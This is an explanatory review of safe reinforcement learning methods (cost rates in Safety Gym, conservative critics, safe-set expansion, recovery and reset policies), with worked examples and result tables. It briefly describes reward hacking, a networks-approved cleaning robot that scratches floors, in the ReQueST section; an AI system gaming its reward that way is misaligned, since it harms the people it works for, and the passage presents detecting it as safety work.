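In Safety Gym, a simulated robot drives to a goal, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding hazards. The program rearranges everything at the start of each episode, so the agent can't just memorise one safe route.

Ray and colleagues recommend judging an algorithm by three numbers: the finished policy's return, its cost, and the average cost over all of training, which they call the cost rate. Suppose two algorithms both produce a policy that spends 20 of an episode's 1,000 steps in a hazard, within a limit of 25. The first had a cost of 20 in all 500 rounds of training, while the second had a cost of 200 in each of the first 100 rounds and 20 in each round after that. The finished policies look equally safe, but the cost rates are 20 and 56 per episode.

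The cost rate can also be misleading. If the second algorithm trained for another 500 rounds at a cost of 20 per round, its average would fall to 38, even though the early harm would be just as great. Readers also need to know how long training lasted.

An average also doesn't show how the cost is spread across episodes. A robot that spends 25 steps of every episode in a hazard has the same average cost as one that spends all 1,000 steps there in one episode out of 40. If only a long stay causes damage, the first robot is never damaged, while the second is wrecked once every 40 episodes.

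Algorithms that aim to meet a safety limit on average often exceed it during training. In *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), CPO and an algorithm with a self-adjusting penalty repeatedly broke the limit on two Safety Gym tasks, especially early in training. Sauté RL, which aims to meet the limit in practically every episode, not just on average, was much safer. However, it still broke the limit in some episodes and earned much less reward.

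### When no batch contains a whole episode

An algorithm can keep the average cost below a limit only if it can measure that cost, which is hard with thousands of parallel copies. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) uses Safety Gym tasks in which an episode lasts 1,000 steps but the learner updates the policy every ten steps. If 2,000 copies start together, every update has 20,000 steps of new data, but the copies complete an episode only once in 100 updates. Between completions, the learner has to reuse the cost of the last complete episode. That figure is out of date, and it doesn't measure any single policy's cost, because 100 successive policies each produced ten steps of the episode.

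Lim and Yoo's solution uses the staggered starts that Bharthulwar and colleagues introduced to give every batch a mixture of stages. With 2,000 copies, there are 100 groups of 20. One group begins at step 0, the next at step 10, and so on up to step 990. Each batch then covers the whole episode in pieces, and the learner adds up the average cost of each piece:

$$\hat{J} = \sum_{m=0}^{M-1} \frac{1}{E_m} \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{group } m}\ \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} c_{e,\,mK+k}$$

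Here $M$ is the number of groups, $E_m$ is the number of copies in group $m$, $K$ is the number of steps between updates, and $c_{e,t}$ is the cost that copy $e$ incurs at step $t$ of its episode. (The general version also discounts later costs.)

Suppose an episode has 30 steps and six copies run in three groups of two, one group at the start of the episode, one in the middle and one near the end. Over the next ten steps, the first group incurs costs of 0 and 2, the second 3 and 5, and the third 1 and 1. The group averages are 1, 4 and 1, so the estimated cost of an episode is 6. If the limit were 5, these ten steps would be enough to show that the policy exceeds it. If all six copies had started together, the first ten steps would have covered only the opening, with an average cost of about 1.

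#### A margin for error

The estimate can still be wrong for two reasons. The copies may happen to have been lucky, and those in the middle of an episode got there under earlier policies, so they may be in situations that the current policy would rarely reach. Lim and Yoo therefore add two safety margins and treat the policy as acceptable only if

$$\hat{J} + \beta + \varepsilon \le d$$

where $d$ is the cost limit, $\beta$ allows for luck and $\varepsilon$ allows for the effect of earlier policies. A neural network estimates $\varepsilon$ by learning which starting situations the current policy would reach more or less often. The margin for luck is

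$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{2S^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{E}} + \frac{7R\ln(2/\delta)}{3(E-1)}$$

Here, $E$ is the total number of copies, $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error (5 per cent in the experiments), $S^2$ is the variance between the copies' estimates, and $R$ is the highest possible estimate from one copy. The program calculates each copy's estimate by multiplying the cost of its ten steps by 100, so $R$ is 1,000.

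Suppose one copy in 20 spends five of its ten steps in a hazard and the others avoid hazards entirely. The estimated cost is then 25 per episode, exactly the limit. With 2,000 copies, $\beta$ is about 11, so the learner treats the cost as 36 and tries to reduce it. Running more copies lets the agent operate closer to the limit because $\beta$ shrinks, falling to about 4.4 with 8,000 copies.

The experiments show the same pattern. These results are for CPO with two simulated robots, a simple point robot and a car, and a cost limit of 25. They are averaged over the last ten updates of eight training runs.

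| Copies and method | Point: reward | Point: cost | Car: reward | Car: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000, all starting together | 15.1 | 55.5 | 29.1 | 65.9 |
| 2,000, staggered, no margin | 14.6 | 27.1 | 25.1 | 28.6 |
| 2,000, staggered, with margin | 7.6 | 13.9 | 18.5 | 14.4 |
| 8,000, staggered, no margin | 21.2 | 27.0 | 32.2 | 26.5 |
| 8,000, staggered, with margin | 18.8 | 21.2 | 29.6 | 21.1 |

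Staggering accounts for most of the drop in cost, but the cost stays below the limit only with the margin. The margin cuts the point robot's reward by almost half with 2,000 copies, by 11 per cent with 8,000, and by less than 2 per cent with 32,000. Nearly all the benefit comes from $\beta$. The allowance for earlier policies made little difference on its own, though it might matter more in tasks where the starting situations depend more on past behaviour. A variant that estimates the cost with a critic was less reliable and exceeded the limit in some tests even with the margins.

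Calculating the margins added less than 4 per cent to the training time. With the same amount of data per update, training the point robot took 19 per cent less time with 8,000 copies running for ten steps than with 2,000 copies running for 40. For the car, the saving was only 2 per cent. Lim and Yoo also compared their method with ordinary training, which uses a few copies and complete episodes. With 8,000 copies, their method reached a similar reward in much less time and kept to the limit better. It saves time by using more runs, as the parallel search for the braking distance does. For the same total number of steps, ordinary training generally earned more reward.

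This matters if the steps can do harm. With 8,000 copies and 500 updates, training takes 40 million steps, equivalent to 40,000 episodes. At 21 steps in hazards per episode, the robots would spend about 840,000 steps in hazards during training while staying within the limit on average.

The guarantee also assumes that the copies are independent, that the data cover every stage of the episode and that the estimate of $\varepsilon$ is large enough. Even then, each check has a 5 per cent chance of error, so the policy could exceed the limit after as many as 25 of 500 updates on average without contradicting the theorem.

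### Limiting the risk at every update

A stricter promise limits the chance of failure for every policy that the agent uses during training. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, try to achieve this with a safety critic that is deliberately pessimistic. The critic learns only from whether the agent has failed, and its output is the estimated chance of a later failure from a given state and action. The method has three safeguards:

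1. Training raises the critic's estimates for actions that the current policy chooses more often than they appear in the records.
2. At each step, the program draws 100 actions from the policy, rejects those with an estimated risk above a threshold, and carries out the least risky of the rest. If it rejects them all, it still carries out the least risky one.
3. Each update may change the policy only slightly, so the agent mostly meets situations similar to those in its records.

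The first safeguard is easiest to see if the critic keeps a separate estimate for every action. Working through the paper's training formula for this case shows that it adds the following amount to the estimated risk of action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{data}}(a \mid s)} - 1\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_{\text{data}}$ gives each action's share of the records, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pessimism. Suppose a car coasted in 10 per cent of the recorded cases and braked in the rest, and its new policy coasts 20 per cent of the time. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the estimated risk of coasting rises by 5 percentage points, while the estimate for braking falls by about half a point. The estimated risk averaged over the new policy's choices never falls, but the critic can underestimate the risk of an action that the policy takes less often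 than it appears in the records.

The threshold in the second safeguard depends on how much of the permitted risk the agent has used:

$$(1-\gamma)\,(\chi - \text{failure rate in the last round})$$

where $\chi$ is the highest acceptable chance of failure per episode and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With a $\chi$ of 3 per cent, a $\gamma$ of 0.99 and a failure rate of 1 per cent in the last round, the threshold for a single action is 0.02 per cent. It has to be this low because small risks add up over an episode. If the last round's failure rate was 3 per cent or more, no action with a positive estimated risk passes.

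#### What the proof establishes

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure rate of each new policy is at most

$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta\right)$$

$\zeta$ is the error in the measured failure rate, $\Delta$ is the amount by which the critic overestimates the risk of the policy's choices, and $\delta$ is the limit on how much an update may change the policy. $\epsilon_C$ is the largest difference that the new policy's choices make to the risk in any state. Larger policy changes raise the upper bound, and more overestimation by the critic lowers it.

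The experiments used a $\delta$ of 0.01 and a $\gamma$ of 0.99, which makes the fraction inside the brackets about $14\,\epsilon_C$. The paper guarantees only that $\epsilon_C$ is at most 2, so the fraction could reach 28. The factor in front of the brackets multiplies that by 100, to 2,800, which is useless as an upper bound on a probability. To cancel the fraction, the critic would have to overestimate the risk by 28, but its estimates can't exceed 1. The proof shows how the safeguards work together, but it doesn't establish the 3 per cent limit for these experiments.

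The results are better evidence. In five simulated tasks, robots had to avoid traps, push a block without toplling it or moving it out of bounds, or walk without falling. The method led to up to 50 per cent fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods, with similar or higher rewards. A stricter limit reduced failures but slowed learning, and the agent still failed quite often even with $\chi$ set to zero. At the start of training the critic has no information about the danger, and it can only learn from failures. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee doesn't hold in this early phase.

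If each episode has a 3 per cent chance of failure, 1,000 parallel copies would crash about 30 times in a single round. Bharadhwaj and colleagues show that if the limit on the chance of failure is lowered in inverse proportion to the square root of training time, the upper bound on total failures grows only with that square root, so training for four times as long would double the bound.

### Expanding a safe set

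An agent that must never fail needs a way to judge an action before trying it. It can start with behaviour known to be safe, measure how far that behaviour stayed from failure, and work out how much further it could go next time.

Suppose an engineer wants the car to start braking as late as possible at 20 m/s. The car needs 40 m to stop, but the engineer doesn't know this. After each run, the engineer measures the gap between the car and the wall, with an error of at most 2 m. The engineer also assumes that starting to brake 1 m later reduces the gap by at most 2 m. (In fact it reduces it by 1 m.) If a car that started braking at $x_0$ left a measured gap of $y$, the gap from a shorter distance $x$ must be at least

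$$y - 2 - 2(x_0 - x)$$

The car may start braking at $x$ only if this number is not negative. The table assumes that the measurements happen to be exact.

| Run | Braking starts at | Gap left | Shortest distance now approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 m | 60 m | 71 m |
| 2 | 71 m | 31 m | 56.5 m |
| 3 | 56.5 m | 16.5 m | 49.3 m |
| 4 | 49.3 m | 9.3 m | 45.6 m |
| 5 | 45.6 m | 5.6 m | 43.8 m |

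With more runs, the approved distance approaches 42 m but never reaches it. Possible measurement error keeps the last 2 m out of reach. No car crashes during this search. But if the gap could shrink by more than 2 m for each metre, perhaps because of an icy patch, the calculation might approve a distance that causes a crash.

Usually nobody knows such firm limits, so many methods instead use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a best estimate and a standard deviation for every untested setting. The program approves a setting only if a value several standard deviations below the estimate would still be safe. For example, if the estimated gap is 10 m with a standard deviation of 4 m, the setting passes a test that subtracts two standard deviations but fails one that subtracts three. The promise then holds only with high probability.

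#### Getting stuck in one region

Suppose a robot arm moves safely with a stiffness setting between 2 and 4 or between 7 and 9, but shakes itself apart in between. A search that starts at 3 stops at 4, because the settings just above 4 are dangerous, so it never reaches 8, even if 8 is the best setting.

*GoSafeOpt* (Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by monitoring the arm's movement while testing settings outside the safe set. The program begins these tests once the search can't expand the current region any further. If the arm is about to leave the states from which a known setting could still take over safely, the program switches to that setting. If the trial ends without a switch, the program adds the new setting to the safe set and continues the search from there. This works only if danger develops slowly enough for the program to switch in time, so it wouldn't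 protect against a setting that broke the arm with its first movement.

### Choosing among safe policies

Methods that keep an explicit list of safe settings work for controllers with only a few adjustable numbers, whereas a neural network has thousands or more. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *ActSafe*, define the safe set indirectly. Their agent learns a model of the environment along with the model's uncertainty, and a policy counts as safe if its expected cost is within the limit under every version of the environment that is still plausible:

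$$\max_{f \,\in\, \mathcal{Q}}\ J_c(\pi, f) \le d$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}$ is the set of plausible versions, and $J_c(\pi, f)$ is the expected cost per episode of policy $\pi$ in version $f$. Suppose the data show only that the car's brakes can slow it at between 4 and 6 m/s². A policy that starts braking 45 m from the wall would crash with the weakest plausible brakes, which need 50 m to stop the car, so the agent may not use it. If further data narrow the range to between 4.8 and 5.2 m/s², the car needs at most 41.7 m, so the policy becomes acceptable.

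At first the agent ignores the reward and chooses the safe policy that leads to the situations where its model is least certain. This improves the model, which enlarges the safe set. Later it looks for the safe policy with the highest reward. An agent that only pursued reward might never leave its original safe set, because actions that improve the model, such as testing a car's brakes properly, may earn no reward.

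As and colleagues prove that the agent's expected cost stays within the limit in every episode with high probability, provided that it starts with at least one safe policy, similar states and actions lead to similar results, and random disturbances follow a bell curve. They also give an upper bound on how many exploratory episodes the agent needs before its policy is close to the best it could safely find. That bound grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by 64 or more.

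In two simple simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart, an agent that used a Gaussian process with a worst-case check incurred no safety cost in ten episodes of exploration. The same method without the check incurred safety costs but ended with a higher reward.

In Safety Gym, As and colleagues also tested a version for robots that learn from camera images, with several neural networks in place of the Gaussian process. It broke the limit much less than three other methods, though one of them earned slightly more reward. But before the comparison, each agent had a warm-up of 200,000 steps, less than 5 per cent of the data, in which nothing penalised unsafe behaviour. On a real robot, someone would have to supervise this phase or replace it with training in a simulator.

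Even when the proof applies, an agent can stay in this safe set and still fail. If the limit is an average of one crash per 100 episodes, a policy with that crash rate belongs to the set. The guarantee is stricter than Lim and Yoo's because it covers every policy the agent uses, but it still limits only an average. Avoiding all failures would require a limit of zero or a safe set made up of states rather than policies.

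### How far a safe set can grow

Yang and colleagues consider the stricter case, where the agent may never enter a forbidden state and nothing is random. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. Find the largest set of states and actions from which the agent can stay safe forever under every possibility that its model allows.
2. Explore all of this set, record what actually happens, and remove every possibility that contradicts the data.

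Yang and colleagues prove that the safe set can't grow unless the second step rules out possibilities beyond it, where the agent has never been. They conclude that safe exploration needs some assumption about smoothness. They use a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the result can change when the state or action changes slightly, like the engineer's assumption about the gap. The steps repeat until both the set and the model stop changing. The final set may be smaller than the true set of recoverable states, and if the true set has several separate parts, the agent will probably find only the one it started in.

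The engineer's assumptions can greatly affect how far the search gets. In a test where the agent pushed an object back and forth along a line, the true Lipschitz constant was 1.73.

| Assumed Lipschitz constant | Share of the true safe set that the agent found |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 0.84% |

A slightly more cautious assumption made the agent stop almost at once. The effect is more gradual in the braking example. If the engineer can change the braking distance only in whole metres, the search ends at 43 m when the assumed loss is 2 m per metre, and at 61 m when it is 20 m per metre. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with an estimate that is too high and lowering it step by step, but never below the true value. An engineer who doesn't know the true value can't be sure when to stop lowering the estimate.

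How much of the safe set the agent finds also depends on its initial model. In the same task, the agent found the whole safe set when it began with exact knowledge of a small central area, but only 0.44 per cent of it when that area was half as wide. In two other tasks, it found 52 per cent of the safe set for a pendulum and 96 per cent for a unicycle that had to avoid an obstacle. The rest of the pendulum's safe set may be impossible to explore safely, or the agent may have missed it because the program only approximates the second step. Doing that step exactly is too slow in general. Even the approximation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of state-action pairs, so Yang and colleagues could use it only on small grids.

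### What someone has to supply beforehand

Each promise depends on knowledge that the agent doesn't acquire by itself.

| Promise | Method | What it assumes | Harm that remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost below a limit | Lim and Yoo | independent copies that cover the whole episode | high costs early in training, and costs up to the limit afterwards |
| Limited risk at every update | Bharadhwaj and colleagues | a reliable failure signal and some real failures to learn from | failures before the critic is accurate, and a small risk afterwards |
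| Only policies from a safe set | As and colleagues | a safe starting policy, smooth dynamics and noise of a known kind | costs up to the limit |
| Only states from a safe set | Yang and colleagues | a model that includes the truth, a limit on abrupt changes and a safe place to start | none if the assumptions hold |

The stricter guarantees require more knowledge, and they can fail without warning if that knowledge is wrong. Lim, Jeong and Lee point out in *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) that safety critics and cost limits still let the agent visit unsafe states during training. They start with a policy that already stays in the safe set, such as an existing controller with some randomness added. The agent learns which of this policy's actions earn the most reward. The new policy multiplies the old policy's probability for each action by a factor that grows with the action's value, so an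 action the old policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, however valuable it seems.

Safety therefore depends on the starting policy. If it sometimes brakes too late, the new policy may do so too. Lim and colleagues accept a small chance of this in practice. When they train the starting policy to imitate recorded safe behaviour, they don't let it control the system, because imitation can also give some probability to actions outside the records.

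A starting policy can also be learned from existing data. SOOPER, the method in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), begins with such a policy and improves it on real hardware. In its hardware test, the agent stayed within the cost limit throughout and learned a nearly optimal policy. More pessimism during learning reduced exploration.

### Learning from imagined failures

A safety critic needs examples of failure, but the failures don't have to happen. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Siddharth Reddy, Jan Leike and colleagues (2019) have a program imagine them and a person judge them. Their method, ReQueST, has four steps:

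1. A model learns from recorded behaviour how the environment responds to actions.
2. The program uses this model to make up sequences of behaviour, without acting in the environment.
3. A person labels these sequences with rewards and marks unsafe states.
4. Neural networks learn to predict the person's labels, and the program makes up new sequences for the person to judge.

The program looks for informative sequences, including those for which the networks predict different rewards and those with an especially high or low predicted reward. Sequences with a high predicted reward help expose reward hacking. If the networks give a high score to a cleaning robot that scratches the floor, the person can correct the score before any real robot scratches a floor.

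Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a navigation task and a car racing game. The networks learned to recognise unsafe states before the agent acted in the environment, and their predictions carried over to new starting conditions better than those of earlier methods. Simulated users provided the labels, however, so the tests don't show how accurately real people would judge imagined behaviour.

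ReQueST can also generate only situations that its environment model can represent. If the records contain only gentle braking on dry roads, the model may predict a comfortable stop where a real car would skid, and the person would then label a crash as safe. Recordings of dangerous situations would make the model more accurate, but someone has to obtain them first. A simulator can provide some of them, though with its own errors, and parallel runs can produce many variations quickly. Unlike a simulator, the person can recognise harm that nobody wrote into the cost function.

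## Getting back from an unsafe state

Methods that limit risk make dangerous states rarer, but a learning agent will still get into some. Researchers use the word "recovery" for at least four different responses. An agent can steer back to safety before anything fails. Someone can reset the robot and its surroundings after a failure. A program can correct a policy that has become too risky, as the cost-reducing update in Wen and colleagues' method does. And a program can undo an agent's changes to the world, for example by restoring a deleted file.

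Suppose the car approaching the wall at 20 m/s is 45 m away. Full braking at 5 m/s² would stop it within 40 m, but its current policy brakes at only 3 m/s² and needs 66.7 m, so the car would hit the wall even though it could still stop in time.

| Kind of recovery | What it does for the car at 45 m |
|---|---|
| Steering back | a second policy brakes at 5 m/s², and the car stops 5 m from the wall |
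| Reset | someone tows away the wreck and puts another car at the start |
| Correcting the policy | cars brake harder after the next update, which comes too late for this one |
| Undoing effects | nothing, except in a simulator |

Only steering back can save this car, and at this speed it makes a difference only between the two failure boundaries, 40 m and 66.7 m from the wall. The second policy also has to take over promptly, because after one more second of braking at 3 m/s², the car would be 26.5 m from the wall at 17 m/s, and the second policy would need 28.9 m to stop it.

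### Handing over to a recovery policy

A policy whose only aim is to bring the agent back to safety is a recovery policy. In *Recovery RL* (2020), Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues combine one with a task policy that pursues the reward and has no safety goal of its own. Their method has four steps:

1. Before training, a person collects examples of failure in a controlled way, for instance by tipping a glass over gently instead of knocking it off the table.
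2. A safety critic learns from these examples to estimate the risk of each action, and the recovery policy learns to choose actions with a low estimated risk.
3. During training, the task policy proposes an action at each step. If the estimated risk is no higher than a threshold, the robot carries the action out. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses the action.
4. The critic and both policies keep learning from the new data.

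A single policy has to balance reward against safety, and using two policies avoids this conflict. For example, a robot that must get through a narrow passage earns reward by going in but risks hitting a wall.

The critic's estimate follows the rule

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 - c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\right]$$

where $c_t$ is 1 in a failure state and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. If a crash is certain to happen in $k$ steps, the estimate is $\gamma^k$. In one navigation task, $\gamma$ was 0.65 and the threshold was 0.1. A certain crash then has an estimated risk of 0.116 when it is five steps away and 0.075 when it is six steps away, so the recovery policy takes over five steps before it. The threshold is therefore not a plain probability of failure, because it also determines how early the handover comes. A higher $\gamma$ gives earlier warning,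 but if it is too high, the critic can no longer tell safe states from unsafe ones.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned both numbers separately for each task, choosing the values that gave the best ratio of successes to failures. The thresholds ranged from 0.05 to 0.35. Measuring that ratio takes trial runs, some of which fail, so tuning on a real robot would cause some of the damage that the method is meant to prevent.

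They used the same ratio, with 1 added to both counts, to compare the method with five earlier ones. It scored 2 to 80 times as high as the best of these across six simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze and lifting a block without toppling its neighbours. On a real surgical robot, which had to move its tip to within 2 mm of a target without entering a forbidden zone, it scored 12 times as high. The ratio exaggerates differences when failures are rare. For example, a method with 100 successes scores 101 if it never fails and 50.5 if it fails once.

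Results were much worse when the critic and the recovery policy started without the examples of failure. Collecting 10,000 steps of this data for the surgical robot took about three hours. In the block-lifting task, 1,000 steps were enough for good results.

A system also needs a rule for returning control to the learner. *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) describes a Google project in which a four-legged robot learned new ways of walking outside a simulator. The recovery policy takes over when the robot's body is too low or tilts too far. A simplified model of the robot then predicts its movement, and the learner gets control back only if every predicted state is safe. Engineers set the height and tilt limits using a theory of which stumbles a robot can recover from, then adjusted them on the real robot while it took random actions.

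The robot learned an energy-saving walk and a narrow "catwalk" without falling. It fell four times while learning to balance on two legs, although that policy had already been trained in simulation. The recovery policy's share of control dropped from 20 per cent to nearly zero for the energy-saving walk. It dropped only from 82.5 to 67.5 per cent for the two-legged balance, so the robot had not yet learned to balance by itself.

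### Learning from actions the agent did not choose

Handing control to the recovery policy complicates learning. Suppose the car's task policy proposes to coast at 45 m, but the recovery policy brakes instead and the car stops safely. The program then needs a rule for whether to credit the coasting or the braking.

Recovery RL records the outcome together with the action that the task policy proposed. In the record, coasting at 45 m therefore leads to a standstill. This is true only for the car with its recovery policy, and it lets the task policy learn that such proposals make no progress. When Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded the executed action instead, the robot rarely completed its task.

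Recovery RL can do this because it can learn the value of actions from data recorded under any policy. PPO and similar algorithms assume that the current policy chose the recorded actions. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) points out that handovers break this assumption and bias every update. The leader-follower methods weight each action by how likely the two policies were to choose it. This doesn't work if the recovery policy always picks exactly one action from a continuous range, because the weight divides by the policy's probability density and such a policy doesn't have one.

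Their correction is to leave the recovery policy's actions out of the policy update but keep their consequences. The update follows the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\left(\sum_{t\,:\,s_t \in \mathcal{R}} \nabla \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\right) r(\tau)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the region where the learner has control, and $r(\tau)$ is the return of the whole rollout, including the part under the recovery policy. The correction works because the probability of a rollout is a product of factors for each step. Changing the learner's parameters changes only the factors for actions the learner chose, so the others disappear from the derivative. If the recovery fails and the robot falls, the low return still counts against the actions that made the handover necessary.

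SafeExplorer, the full method, adds three things to this:

- **A direct value for handovers.** The robot earns nothing while the recovery policy has control. If a recovery takes ten steps and ends in a state worth 100, a discount of 0.99 makes the handover state worth about 90. If it ends in a fall, the handover state gets the discounted penalty for falling. The critic doesn't have to guess either value.
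- **Selective imitation.** The learner copies the recovery policy's actions, but only from recoveries that succeeded.
- **A growing region.** The learner starts with control only close to a normal upright posture, and the permitted height and tilt widen as training goes on.

Daneshmand and colleagues tested it on three simulated robots: HalfCheetah, which moves in two dimensions, the four-legged Ant, and a model of the Go1 robot dog. Each figure is an average over ten training runs, and rewards cannot be compared between robots.

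| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with PPO and Recovery RL's way of recording actions | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reward with SafeExplorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 1,298 | 15 | 3,855 |
| Ant | 37,600 | 51,987 | 866 | 2,698 |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 1,753 | 830 | 5,509 |

SafeExplorer matched or exceeded PPO's reward on every robot, and PPO reached only 259 on Ant. The middle column shows that Recovery RL's records work poorly with PPO, but this isn't evidence against Recovery RL with its original algorithm. CPO, which limits average cost and has no recovery policy, fell about as rarely as SafeExplorer on Ant (838 times) but earned less than half the reward. On Go1, CPO fell 37,364 times, more than plain PPO.

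These counts exclude the falls that happened while the recovery policies were learning. Counting all of those falls toward a single training run shrinks the reduction compared with PPO from 255-fold to 21-fold on HalfCheetah, from 43-fold to 2-fold on Ant, and from 21-fold to 2.8-fold on Go1. For Ant, this implies about 18,000 earlier falls. Falls in a simulator do no harm, and several later training runs can share the same recovery policy, but an engineer who had to train that policy on a real robot would gain much less.

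Success on Ant depended more on selective imitation than on the corrected update. Every version without selective imitation reached the target reward in at most two of ten training runs, while the full method reached it in all ten. Nearly 9 per cent of recoveries on Ant ended in a fall, so the robot had to learn to manage without the recovery policy. When that policy was switched off after training, the full method still earned a reward of more than 3,000. On Go1 the robot did less well alone, and the recovery policy still had control about 5 per cent of the time at the end of training.

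A bad enough recovery policy is worse than none. On a fourth simulated robot, Walker2D, poor recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as plain PPO, and the robot didn't learn its task. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how many falls a recovery policy prevents before using it in training.

### When the handover comes too late

A recovery policy has its own failure boundary, so the handover threshold has to fit the policy the agent actually has, including its delays. If the car's recovery policy brakes at 4.5 m/s² instead of the full 5, it needs 44.4 m to stop from 20 m/s, and a handover at 42 m ends in a crash that full braking would have prevented. If the car also coasts for half a second before the program reacts, it travels another 10 m, and the handover has to begin at 54.4 m.

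Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, studied this with a simulated cart that balances a pole and a simulated drone, both of which fail if the controller does nothing. They first trained a recovery policy from all kinds of starting states, then kept it fixed while a second policy learned to reach target positions. The program estimated how many steps the recovery policy would need to bring the system back to a calm state, averaging the worst tenth of outcomes. If the estimate was too high, the recovery policy took over.

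The cart made between 0 and 27 mistakes per training run, and the drone made between 0 and 7. All the cart's mistakes happened while the recovery policy was already in control, so the program had detected the danger but switched too late. The number of mistakes depended strongly on the recovery policy. Of the four trained for the cart, one led to no mistakes in any of three training runs, while the worst led to more than 25 in a single run. In a typical failure, the networks' risk estimates differed widely just before the mistake, which suggests that the recovery policy had had little training in such states.

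The same pattern appears in Recovery RL. In the maze with known positions and the two block-lifting tasks, between 83 and 99 per cent of failures happened after the recovery policy took over. In the two tasks where the robot had only camera images, most failures happened before any handover, because the critic missed the danger. The counts don't show whether failures after the handover came from a late warning or a weak recovery policy. To find out, an engineer would have to return to the moment of the handover and try better policies from there, which is possible in a simulator.

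Handing over earlier is the obvious remedy, but it limits what the agent can learn. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues tried three rules for the cart:

| Recovery policy takes over above | Learner gets control back below | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 70 steps | 70 steps | many mistakes, most targets reached |
| 30 steps | 30 steps | no mistakes, few targets reached |
| 70 steps | 30 steps | few mistakes, about 70 per cent of targets reached |

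With a single limit of 70, the learner gets control back as soon as the estimate falls to 69 and can go straight back into danger. The gap between 70 and 30 prevents this. But for the drone, a gap made the flight less stable, and equal limits were safer. Even with the best rule for the cart, the learner reached fewer targets than one without any protection, which reached about 98 per cent. Some targets lay close to the end of the track, where the recovery policy kept intervening.

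### Learning to reset

A recovery policy only has to reach some nearby safe state, whereas a reset has to return the robot and its equipment to the start, which outside a simulator is usually a person's job. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained a second policy to do this work:

1. The task policy attempts the task. Before each action, the program checks how well the reset policy expects to get back to the start afterwards.
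2. If the prospects are too poor, the robot doesn't take the action, and the reset policy takes over at once.
3. Otherwise the attempt runs its course, and then the reset policy tries to return to the start. It earns reward for being in a state like the starting one.
4. If it fails a set number of times, the program asks a person for a manual reset.

Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as the ability to return, and the check in step 1 makes this something the robot learns. As the reset policy improves, it can return from more places, and the task policy may explore further.

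In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a puck and can knock it out of reach, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half the manual resets, though it learned more slowly. A two-legged runner on a cliff needed roughly a tenth of the resets and ended with a much higher reward, because it no longer spent training time lying at the bottom. Allowing four reset attempts instead of one cut manual resets in the pushing task by a further factor of 2.5, but it reduced the reward by up to a quarter because the robot learns nothing during extra attempts from a position it can't recover from.

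Resets also help when nothing can go wrong. In one task, a robot had to catch a ball in a cup. Without resets, once the robot caught the ball, it kept it in the cup for the reward and never practised catching it from below. The reset policy made it drop the ball and start again.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a robot can learn to avoid a dangerous state only after it has entered that state or a similar one and needed a manual reset. Their method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a puck out of reach. They ran all their experiments in simulation, where a program can check exactly whether the robot is back at the start, whereas a real robot has to judge this from its sensors.

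### Does a safety net encourage risk?

If being rescued carries no penalty, a learner has no reason to avoid needing rescue. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (2020), Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues studied this with an automatic teacher that has several ready-made ways of rescuing a student agent. The teacher doesn't need to know how to do the task, just as a parent who can't ride a bicycle can still catch a child who falls off one.

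In one test, students crossed a grid of ice and lakes. A soft rescue put a student back where it had been one step earlier, and a hard rescue sent it back to the start. With soft rescues alone, the students learned where the goal was but then stopped improving, because they could get out of mistakes in a way they couldn't without the teacher. With hard rescues alone, they didn't explore enough to find the goal. The best sequence started with soft rescues and then switched to hard ones.

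In the other test, students had to land a simulated spacecraft on rugged ground. A narrow safety zone kept them close to a good approach path, and a wide zone gave them more freedom. The table gives averages over ten students.

| Training | Crashes during training | Safe landings afterwards | Crashes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 1,228.8 | 90.1% | 7.9% |
| Narrow zone only | 1.0 | 72.4% | 30.0% |
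| Wide zone only | 3.4 | 81.4% | 17.6% |
| Narrow zone, then wide | 1.6 | 88.4% | 10.5% |

Training was safest with the narrow zone, but it produced the most dangerous students because they had never experienced large parts of the space around them and had not learned what to do there. The teacher that changed zones avoided most of this problem, and training with it was still almost free of crashes.

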